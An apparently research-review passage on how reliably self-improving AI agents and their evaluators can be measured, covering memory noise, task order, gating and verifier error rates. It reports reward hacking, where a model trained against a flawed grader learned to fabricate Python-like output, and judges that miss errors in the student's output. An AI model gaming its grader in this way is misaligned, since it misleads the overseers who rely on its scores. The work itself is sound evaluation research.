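Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) checked how much run-to-run noise matters for two published systems in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves short general lessons from successes and failures. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories on three web-browsing benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Earlier experiments had mostly reported a single run, so Ye and colleagues ran every setting three times. After each task they gave the memory system the benchmark's own result, to avoid the extra noise from a model guessing whether the task had succeeded.

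On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. In 24 comparisons, covering two methods on twelve task categories, the standard deviation rose in 17, fell in five and stayed the same in two.

With memory, the standard deviation across three runs rose by more than half in 11 of the 24 cases. About seven would be expected to rise that much even if memory had no effect on the spread, because a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. The effect also varied by model, with ReasoningBank increasing the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that runs differ a lot is stronger than the evidence that memory makes them differ more. For instance, the best and worst runs of GPT-OSS-120B with ReasoningBank were 13.2 points apart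 on WebArena's Reddit tasks.

The average gain from memory was small. ReasoningBank raised the WebArena pass rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, with a p-value of 0.23, so the gain could easily be due to chance. After three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.07. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the pass rate by 0.7 points.

The ReasoningBank paper had reported a much larger gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. GPT-5-mini scores 55.3% on those tasks with no memory, so it may have less to learn from its notes. That can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.0 points when Ye and colleagues ran it on all 812 tasks.

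### What the order of tasks hides

All these runs used the benchmarks' default order, in which the easier tasks tend to come first. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the pass rate of the agent without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. This agent treats every task separately, so it cannot have got worse. A self-improving agent's pass rate would also decline steeply along the same sequence, and anyone who plotted it might blame the agent's revisions.

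The default task order may also help the memory, since an agent that starts with easy tasks can learn from successes before it tries hard ones. Ye and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tasks into two random orders. On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory in the default order, but averaged 4.5 points below it after shuffling. Agent Workflow Memory lost 5.7 points in one shuffled order and 5.0 in the other. On VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory lost at least 2 points in both shuffled orders, while ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the agent without memory.

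Task order affects other memory systems too, but not always in the same direction. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1% when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6% when tasks came in random order. Holding back a few related records and saving them as a batch recovered 45% of the difference. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent that uses memory to predict what its environment will return. On ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the agent's accuracy was 42.4% with shuffled tasks and 38.0% with grouped ones, perhaps because shuffling gave it more varied examples early on.

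The order of training tasks can affect an agent's scores even after its memory stops changing. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) varied only the order of the training tasks, then froze the resulting memories and tested them all on the same coding problems. The scores still varied with the training order, but they varied less when a controller could reject updates to the memory.

### Wrong lessons in the memory

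Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's notes to find out what was going wrong. One WebArena task asks whether Duquesne University is within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. The map site failed to produce a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3, and correctly answered yes. It then saved this method as a fallback. The agent retrieved the note in later map tasks, so a chance failure to load a page changed how it handled maps for the rest of the run. The earlier the note had entered the memory, the more often the agent used it.

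Other notes contained advice to use an API (a way for programs to exchange data directly), though the agent could only operate a browser. Notes about asking the user for confirmation appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs. No user was there to reply, so an agent that followed these notes could wait until its time ran out.

Some of the bad lessons came from an unclear task or a faulty grader. One task asked the agent to "show me something" for teeth grinding. This meant finding a mouth guard on a shopping site, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. It then noted that it should always gather details about the patient first. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grader accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it should have checked for other accounts.

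To reduce such errors, Ye and colleagues gave the memory-writing part of the system the grading criteria, a record of failed clicks, and an instruction to avoid API solutions and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's pass rate rose by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss, but the figure is about 44% if the loss is measured against the agent without memory. The agent with memory still did worse than the agent without it in both orders, and the rest of the loss has no known cause.

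### A frozen model that seems to learn

Noise can also produce false gains and losses in a model that is not being trained. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve when it trains on its own answers. As a control, the researchers ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the model, Qwen3-8B. The frozen copy answered 200 mathematics problems twice, choosing the most likely next word at every step. Between the two passes, it appeared to learn six problems and forget nine.

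Most of these changes arose because servers process many requests together. The grouping affects how a server rounds its calculations, which can be enough to change a word and then the whole answer. When Xu and colleagues sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between passes, compared with four when they sent one at a time. A better remedy was to sample 128 answers to each problem and count a change only if the share of correct answers clearly crossed 50%. By that measure, the frozen model appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

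Noise is harder to rule out when successes are rare. Some researchers count a problem as newly solvable if the model fails all 128 attempts before training and succeeds at least once in 128 afterwards. By this measure, the frozen model gained 7 of the 25 competition problems it had not solved before, or 28%. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts, and if it does, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

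Researchers can estimate run-to-run noise by evaluating an unchanged model repeatedly, then subtract it from the change measured after training. Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, because each of their experiments began with one. Pairing each evaluation with every other gave 110 before-and-after comparisons. On average, the untrained model solved 17.6% of the problems in the second evaluation that it had failed in the first. After training with STaR, which trains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer, the figure was 32.0%, about 14 points higher. But individual comparisons of the untrained model ranged from 0% to 36.4%, so even 32.0% could be chance.

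Running a control only once can also mislead researchers. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains in the first comparison between evaluations of the frozen model, but the false-gain rate over all 110 pairs was still 5.8%. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations of the frozen model were too few to estimate this rate reliably, while nine were enough. They got better results by pooling all eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem, then testing each problem separately with a correction for the number of tests. This method produced no false gains when they treated any one of the eleven evaluations as if it came from a trained model.

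Measured this way, some declines are clearly real. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the frozen model typically lost eight over four tests. After three rounds of STaR, the trained model had lost 106 and gained 149. More than half of the 106 losses were larger than any drop the frozen model showed on a single problem in twenty comparisons. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run, so the average alone would have hidden these losses. Xu and colleagues chose problems near the model's limit so that losses would be easy to see, and an ordinary test would probably show fewer.

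A frozen control doesn't rule out every false decline. In another experiment, the model learned from a stronger model's solutions and picked up its wordy style. After one round, the share of answers that hit the length limit had risen from 16.5% to 65.3%, and the grader marked those unfinished answers wrong. The frozen model's style never changed, so comparing the two models' scores would have suggested a real decline. Logging answer lengths revealed the problem.

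### Lucky scores and familiar tasks

A gate that admits whichever version scores higher will tend to admit versions that scored well by chance. To measure this effect, Zeng and colleagues retested every version from sixteen Terminal-Bench runs on the same tasks the gate had used. The scores recorded during the runs had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the new tests the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

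Testing an agent only on the tasks it used to revise itself can't show whether its gains carry over to other tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati tested for this with 27 agents that wrote their own scaffolds. Each agent played five games, revised its code, played them again and made a second revision. The average score rose by 8.42 points on those five games but by only 2.80 on twenty games not used in the revisions. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no benefit on the other games.

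An average change near zero can include agents that really got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati chose three of the 27 agents in advance for repeated testing. One had gained 30.8 points on the held-out games, one had lost 16.6, and the third had changed too little to tell whether it had improved or declined. The interval for the loss runs from −28.2 to −5.0, which excludes zero.

### The symptom detector that swung

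Pythia, the program whose brain-fog detector swung between finding every case and finding none, ran with few of these controls. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, by Cameron Cagan and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes the experiment. Pythia revised its prompts using 200 patient notes labelled by clinicians, and the researchers kept another 200 labelled notes for validation. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B and started with a prompt that contained only the name of the symptom. In each round, Pythia generated explanations for either its missed cases or its false alarms, then used them to write a new prompt. Correcting either kind of error produced more of the other.

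The researchers ran seven iterations for each of three symptoms and reported no repeat runs. They scored the prompts with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is zero if the detector finds none of the real cases.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, iteration 1 | F1, iteration 7 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (iteration 2) |
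| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (iteration 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (iteration 6) |

*Validation scores of Pythia's prompts.*

At iterations 3 and 6, the brain-fog detector found no cases. Its F1 was zero, but its accuracy was still between 95% and 97%.

All three symptoms ended with a lower F1 score than they started with, but the table fits oscillation better than steady degradation. If the shortness-of-breath run had stopped one iteration earlier, it would have shown a slight improvement. The researchers also concluded that rarer symptoms declined more, but shortness of breath, the most common of the three, lost a larger share of its F1 than chest pain did.

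The brain-fog figures are based on about six patients (3% of 200 notes), so each patient changes sensitivity by 17 points. Every prompt was tested on the same notes, so the swings reflect changes in the prompts. We don't know whether another run or another six patients would produce the same pattern.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent sent Pythia in a new direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this gave an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes but zero on the validation notes. In the second, a selector agent let all seven iterations finish, then picked the prompt with the best development score. This avoided the collapse, and in its article on the work, MGH recommends letting a chaotic process run and then picking the best outcome.

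The selector chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms. Stopping there would have given the same results with much less computation, so this experiment is stronger evidence for discarding bad revisions than for continuing to revise. Lehmann and Vahdati provide better evidence for choosing a version after the run. When they took the version of each agent that did best on the five development games, the average gain on the held-out games rose from 2.80 to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They devised this rule after the experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new agents.

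### A minimum protocol

To claim that a self-improvement loop makes an agent worse (or better), researchers need at least four things.

- **Repeated whole runs.** Each run starts from the original agent, with an empty memory. Testing one finished agent many times measures only σ.
- **A no-change control.** A copy with its revisions switched off does the same tasks, with the same number of tests. The result is the difference between the two agents, not the difference between the first round and the last.
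- **Shuffled order.** Every run gets a new random order, and the control gets the same one. Researchers can then compare the runs in pairs, the kind of analysis that more than halved WhyLab's reported benefit.
- **Held-out tasks.** Neither the agent nor its gate sees these tasks or their results during the run. The final comparison uses fresh tests, not the scores that got a version through the gate.

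The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two methods at the usual 5% significance level:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

In 171 published results, the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. If single scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, detecting that lead takes 23 runs per method. Three runs per method would reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. Ye and colleagues spend about $25 on one WebArena run with GPT-5-mini, so 23 runs of a self-improvement loop and 23 of its control would cost roughly $1,150, plus the held-out tests.

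These checks don't help if the grader rewards the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Often the sentence told the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The original gains were larger than the noise, and held-out tasks with the same grader would have shown them too.

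## How reliable the evaluator must be

An evaluator can reject a good change, which leaves the agent as it was, or accept a bad one, which makes the agent worse. No practical evaluator avoids both mistakes, so anyone who runs a self-improvement loop needs to know how often the evaluator can be wrong before the loop does more harm than good.

### When good changes become scarce

The following calculation is an illustration, like the toy agent with one error. Suppose that a share p of the agent's proposals is good, and that a good change helps as much as a bad one hurts. The evaluator accepts a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the good proposals and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the bad ones. The expected progress per proposal is then

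p·TPR − (1 − p)·FPR

Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of good changes (TPR = 0.8) and 20% of bad ones (FPR = 0.2). If 30% of the proposals are good, expected progress is 0.24 − 0.14 = +0.10. If only 10% are good, it is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10. Expected progress is zero when 20% are good (p = 0.2), because the evaluator then accepts as many bad changes as good ones.

Good proposals probably become scarcer as a loop continues, because the agent fixes the obvious faults first. The shop agent's early proposals might repair broken date handling, while its fiftieth might reword a rule that already works. A loop could therefore improve, level off and start to degrade even if the evaluator and the gate stay the same. It might not degrade far, since each new fault gives the agent something to repair, which raises p again. In that case the agent would churn, staying near p = 0.2 and admitting about 16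 good and 16 bad edits per 100 proposals.

The tolerable error rate shrinks quickly as p falls. With a TPR of 0.8, these are the highest false-positive rates at which the loop breaks even:

| Share of good proposals | Highest tolerable FPR |
|---|---|
| 30% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 2% | 1.6% |

A stricter gate can help. Requiring approval from two evaluations with independent errors lowers the TPR to 0.64, but it also lowers the FPR to 0.04, so progress at p = 0.1 is +0.028 instead of −0.10. The second approval adds nothing if the second evaluation repeats the first one's mistakes.

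The boundary also moves if good and bad changes have effects of different sizes. If a bad change sets the agent back twice as far as a good change advances it, the same evaluator gives expected progress of −0.04 even at p = 0.3.

### The Variance Inequality

This calculation counts whole changes. An agent that trains its own weights moves in small steps instead, and Przemyslaw Chojecki derives a condition for such steps in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*. His Variance Inequality states that a step improves the agent on average if

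ρS² > (ηL/2) · (ρ²S² + σ₁² + σ₂²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the slope of the true score, or how fast the score would rise if the agent moved in the best direction.
- ρ is the alignment between the agent's internal score and the true score, from −1 to 1.
- σ₁² is generation noise, the randomness that comes from the particular tasks and answers the agent happens to sample.
- σ₂² is evaluation noise, the random error in judging those answers.
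- L is the curvature, an upper limit on how quickly the slope can change.
- η is the step size.

The left side is the gain from moving in roughly the right direction. The right side is the most the agent can lose because the surface curves downward. Noise adds to this loss because the curvature also affects random movement. Both sides are per unit of step size, and only the loss grows with η.

For example, let S = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, with both noise terms equal to 4. The inequality then holds for steps smaller than 0.19. A perfect evaluator would remove σ₂² but raise the limit only to 0.34, because the generation noise remains. Without any noise, the condition reduces to ηLρ < 2, which is the toy agent's limit of hg < 2 in different notation. If ρ is positive, a small enough step always satisfies the inequality, so an engineer can compensate for a noisy evaluator by taking smaller steps.

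The inequality is a *sufficient* condition for the agent to improve on average, provided its assumptions also hold. If the inequality fails, the agent may get worse, but it can still improve, because L is a worst case and the surface may be flatter than L allows. On a phase diagram, the inequality would mark a region where improvement is guaranteed, but not where degradation begins. It also covers only a single step, so a loop that satisfies it at one step may violate it later, once the slope has flattened.

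Chojecki derives this result by assuming that systematic error in the evaluation is negligible and that generation noise and evaluation noise are unrelated. Both assumptions are doubtful when a model judges its own answers. He applies the inequality to that case anyway, and concludes that self-judging usually fails because the evaluation is as noisy as the answers. He calls this the Hallucination Barrier. The conclusion depends on his claim that realistic curvatures and step sizes rarely satisfy the inequality, but he gives no measurements to support that claim.

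### Why reinforcement learning tolerates a worse evaluator

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on mathematics and code. The model attempts the same problem several times, an evaluator marks each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the evaluator marks some attempts wrongly at random. Let b be the chance that the model gives a bad answer. In their simplest case, with η as the learning rate, b changes at the rate

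−η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the marks and J = TPR − FPR. Statisticians call J the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers bad answers. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether bad answers die out or take over.

Training still favors good answers when they are scarce, although the same scarcity made the gate fail in the first calculation. This is because training compares attempts with one another, while a gate adds up whatever it admits. With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and 10% good attempts, the evaluator accepts 26% of all attempts. A good attempt scores 0.54 above that average, and a bad one scores 0.06 below it. Bad attempts therefore become rarer, even though most of the accepted attempts are bad. If the model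 never solves a problem, however, it learns nothing from it because there are no good attempts to reward.

To test the analysis, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the marks at random. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | Good answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
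|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

An evaluator only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while the model still improved somewhat with one that rejected 70% of good answers. At every setting, the model's ability changed in the direction the theory predicts. But the table has only one row below zero and none between 0 and 0.3, so it doesn't show how sharp the boundary is between improvement and decline.

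The theory also predicts that random errors affect only the speed of learning. At J = 0.5, a model would need roughly twice as many steps but would end up equally good. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy evaluators were still behind.

Rad and colleagues call J = 0 a phase transition, but they also derive that any penalty pulling the model back towards its original behaviour makes the transition gradual. With such a penalty, which many engineers add, the model settles at an intermediate error rate that shifts as J crosses zero.

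### Random errors and repeated ones

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked for the point at which random errors start to matter. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. For each group of attempts at a problem, they inverted all the test results with a set probability, the noise rate. At noise rates up to 20%, the final score on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean training. At 30% the score was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% and above it fell substantially. These thresholds are approximate because each setting had only three to six runs, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

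The noise in this experiment was also unusually easy to overcome. Plesner and colleagues drew it afresh each time the model returned to a problem, so a wrong verdict in one pass was likely to be right in the next. A real evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, against 90.0% with real tests. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in the kind as well as the number of errors they made.

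An evaluator that repeats the same error can do damage that its average error rate would not predict. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately flawed evaluators. An evaluator that rejected correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format. Evaluators that accepted particular wrong answers did lasting harm. One accepted any answer close to the right number. By about step 50, almost every attempt earned the reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off too low.

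Two other evaluators accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and its accuracy also levelled off. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then make up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

The "python" evaluator never rejected a correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and its Youden index could not fall below zero. By the rule of Rad and colleagues, the model should have improved or at worst stayed the same. The rule assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any bad answer, but this evaluator accepted one family of bad answers every time, and those answers were easier to produce than correct arithmetic. The model rarely wrote "python" at the start of training, so the false-positive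 rate measured then was very low.

Egashira and colleagues also found error patterns that led to collapse when the evaluator accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. Accepting them on both sides, which is a strictly higher error rate, led only to a plateau. An engineer who tests an evaluator on the current model's answers therefore learns how it treats those answers, and may learn little about how it treats the answers that training will produce. (Models can also collapse when every reward is correct, for reasons that have nothing to do with the evaluator.)

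### Changing only the filter

The clearest evidence that the evaluator affects the outcome comes from an experiment that varied only the evaluator. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write complete small video games. In each round, the model wrote games, a filter selected some of them, and the researchers retrained the model on the selected games and 111 reference games. Before the first round, 8.8% of the model's games in four unfamiliar genres started without errors.

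The strict filter kept only games that started without errors. The lenient filter opened and closed each project, and accepted 887 of 888 games. The researchers took 67 games from each filter and kept the rest of the procedure identical. Of the 67 games from the lenient filter, 54 were broken. After one round, 13.6% of the model's new games started without errors when the strict filter was used, compared with 8.6% for the lenient one (p = 0.0012). After three rounds with the strict filter, the share rose to 42.2%.

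Zhou and colleagues then measured how the gain depends on precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They trained a smaller model on 1,300 solutions to programming problems and replaced some of the correct solutions with wrong ones. Over 23 training runs, the average gains on 470 other problems were as follows:

| Correct share of the training solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|
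| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. This contradicts the equal weights in the first calculation, which would make a batch that is three-quarters wrong clearly harmful. In this experiment, a wrong solution did little damage beyond taking the place of a correct one. This is plausible because ordinary failed programs are wrong in many different ways, so the model has no consistent error to learn from them. The equal weights may be more accurate for system prompts, where a bad line affects every later task.

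The filter's precision also affected how much the model gained from extra searching. When the model wrote 32 candidate solutions per problem instead of 8, it gained another 1.62 points if the filter required all tests to pass. If the filter accepted partly working programs, it gained only 0.31 points, which could be chance. The model scored higher with the strict filter and 8 candidates than with the looser filter and 32.

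### Which mistake costs more

When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct solutions from the filter, the result fell by only 0.03 points, because enough correct solutions were left to fill the training set. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.58 points. For this kind of training, an evaluator that is too strict is therefore better than one that is too lenient.

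The advice may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where training pushes the model away from a rejected correct answer instead of just leaving it out. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using evaluators that either rejected 25% of correct answers or accepted 25% of wrong ones, so that J was the same. When the evaluator rejected correct answers, the model's attempts during training scored 0.608, compared with 0.696 under an error-free evaluator. On new problems, rejecting correct answers again looked worse than accepting wrong ones, by 1.90 points, but the interval runs from 5.08 points worse to 0.96 better.

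Rad and colleagues had found the opposite. At J = 0.3, their model learned more from an evaluator that rejected good answers than from one that accepted bad ones. Their formula suggests that both results could be right, because the speed of learning depends on J/σ, and σ depends on the share of answers that are correct at the start. Their model started with about 13% of its answers correct. If every problem had that average difficulty, J/σ would be 1.6 for the evaluator that rejected good answers and 0.7 for the one that accepted bad ones. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where roughly 70% of attempts were correct, the same calculation gives 1.5 and 1.8. On this account, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections until the model gets 50% of its answers right, and less harm after that. Nobody has tested this by following one model from weak to strong.

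### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An evaluator that judges every final answer correctly can still accept solutions that contain errors. Suppose a solution states that 9 × 5 = 50, and a later error brings the total back to the correct 45. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this solution, and the model trains on the bad arithmetic.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared filters over five rounds of self-training. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained only on its own solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set. The strictest filter required a correct answer and also recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. In the first round, it rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers.

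| What the loop kept | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One random solution per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Solutions with the correct answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Solutions with the model's most common answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Correct answers with checked reasoning | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The same loop gave different results depending on the filter. Without verification, both scores rose in the first round and then declined. With answer checking, they levelled off and slipped slightly, and with reasoning checks, they were still rising at the end.

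With 500 questions, the standard error of a MATH-500 score is about 2.2 points, so the fall from 45.5% to 41.4%, taken alone, could be due to chance. The fall on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and the gap between 41.4% and 51.2% are both much larger than sampling error. Zhang does not report how much repeated training runs differ. The filters also produced different amounts of training data. In the first round, the loop kept 7,473 solutions without verification, 30,983 with reasoning checks and 46,836 with answer checks. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the amounts.

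The reasoning check also had gaps. It required only 80% of the calculations it could read to be correct, and it passed any solution in which it could read none. In principle, a model could have learned to write arithmetic that the check couldn't read. But after five rounds, 11.6% of the correct solutions from the model trained with this check contained no readable calculation, compared with 20.9% for the model trained with answer checking.

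### Why undetected errors survive

Suppose an agent has 40 faults and its evaluator can detect 30 of them. In each round, the agent repairs half of the remaining detectable faults. After three rounds, about 4 detectable faults remain, along with the 10 that the evaluator cannot detect. The evaluator's count has fallen by almost 90%, from 30 to 4, but the true number has fallen by only about two-thirds, from 40 to 14.

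The loop doesn't select against the other 10, since an agent with such a fault gets the same score as an agent without it. More rounds don't help, because these faults fall in the evaluator's blind spots, meaning the kinds of error it misses every time. If the evaluator instead missed a random quarter of the faults at each inspection, a fault would escape three inspections in a row only once in 64 times.

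*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a model accepts wrong solutions to mathematics problems when it judges them without knowing the correct answers. The solutions came from smaller "student" models. Better students made fewer mistakes, but the judge accepted a larger share of them. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion.

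This gives a self-improving agent with a fixed evaluator a second way to cross the boundary found in the first calculation. As the agent improves, good proposals become scarcer and the false-positive rate may also rise.

Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, but at least one also rejected correct ones. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter student's wrong solutions, while two stronger judges accepted between 5% and 9%. One of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all solutions, although only 39% were wrong.

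Rajput and colleagues also ran a training loop in which a stronger model replaced each rejected solution and the 7-billion-parameter student trained on the replacements. The judge rated about 3% of the delivered answers wrong, and this figure barely changed between rounds, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. The student was getting worse, and no metric based on the judge's ratings showed it. Each loop ran only once, so another run might degrade differently, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is too large to be chance.

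None of the researchers' loops improved a student, so they used a simulation to show an agent improving until only undetected errors remained. With a flawed evaluator, the share of wrong answers delivered fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there, while with a perfect one it fell to zero. The theory had predicted a floor of 33%, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted at the start. The simulated student did better because learning from detected errors also corrected some undetected ones. Four evaluators with independent blind spots lowered the floor to 14%, and checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth lowered it to 22%.

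Training can help an evaluator catch errors it would otherwise miss. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studied a model that repeatedly revised its answer after comments from an evaluator. When the evaluator was untrained, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the evaluator to imitate a copy of itself that could read the correct solution, which makes flaws easier to find. Without seeing the solution, the trained evaluator improved the model's final accuracy on hard mathematics problems by up to a factor of two.

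Part of this gain came from better comments. Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdicts and varied only the comments. The untrained evaluator's comments raised accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points over a bare "incorrect", and the trained evaluator's comments added another 3.2 points. Useful comments raise p, as defined in the first calculation, so an evaluator that explains its verdicts need not be as reliable as one that only accepts or rejects.

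### A platform that measured its own evaluators

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examines how much of a self-improvement loop can run without a person. Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, whose platform for AI agents can change an agent's prompt, tools, skills or weights. They propose that a change should go live unattended only if the platform has measured the evaluator's strength and found it adequate, and has kept the old version.

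They define strength as the Matthews correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It runs from −1 to 1 and is related to the Youden index by

strength = J · √(c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a)))

where c is the share of cases that are truly good and a is the share that the evaluator accepts. The two measures always have the same sign, and they are equal when a = c. An evaluator that approves everything has a strength of zero, however high its plain accuracy.

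Before training a model, the platform had a language model score the training data from 0 to 1 for diversity. This judge was supposed to lower the score when a few source tasks supplied most of the examples, and everyone had assumed it worked. Wang and Qi tested 37 combinations of judge, prompt and data, each at four levels of imbalance. In 9 of the 37, the score was the same at all four levels. In one setup that was in live use, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, and the platform reported no error. The judge gave the same score when the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from its prompt.

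All nine failures involved the smallest of three judge models, but that model also ran 33 of the 37 combinations, so the count alone proves little. A comparison on identical data is more convincing, because both larger models lowered their scores as the imbalance grew and the small one did not. The small judge did respond to imbalance when the data were more varied, so it failed only under some conditions. Replacing the vague instruction with a numerical rule (a score of at most 0.10 if one source supplies more than half of the examples) fixed the problem in all 30 matched runs. Testing a judge by deleting the property it is meant to assess and checking whether its score changes took 40 model calls.

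Wang and Qi then measured evaluators on simulated airline customer service, using 80 recorded attempts at 20 tasks. A language-model judge had a strength of 0.70, and a program that checked for the expected actions had 0.67. The judge accepted 10% of the failed attempts and rejected 21% of the successful ones, while the program accepted 21% of the failed attempts and rejected 12% of the successful ones. If both kept these rates when judging proposed changes, the judge's boundary would be 11% good proposals by the first calculation, and the program's would be 19%. A loop can therefore safely rely on one evaluator for much longer than on another of almost equal strength.

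Those rates are rough, because all four of the judge's false acceptances came from the same task. When counted by task, its false-acceptance rate could be as high as 37%. To show that an evaluator accepts no more than 5% of failures, an engineer would need to test it on about 59 separate failed tasks and find no false acceptances.

Wang and Qi's experiment did not establish that a weaker evaluator chooses worse changes. They randomly corrupted the reference verdicts and used them to choose among eight versions of the prompt. As the evaluator's strength fell from 1 to 0, the chosen version's pass rate on held-out tasks dropped by 6.7 percentage points relative to the best choice. This drop was not significant (p = 0.23), and there was no trend on a second set of tasks, in retail. The experiment was unlikely to detect an effect because the version a perfect evaluator would have picked was only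 6.9 points better than the average one. Confirming the trend would take about 220 held-out tasks instead of 20. Because the corruption was random, the experiment could not measure the effect of a blind spot.

### What undoing a change can repair

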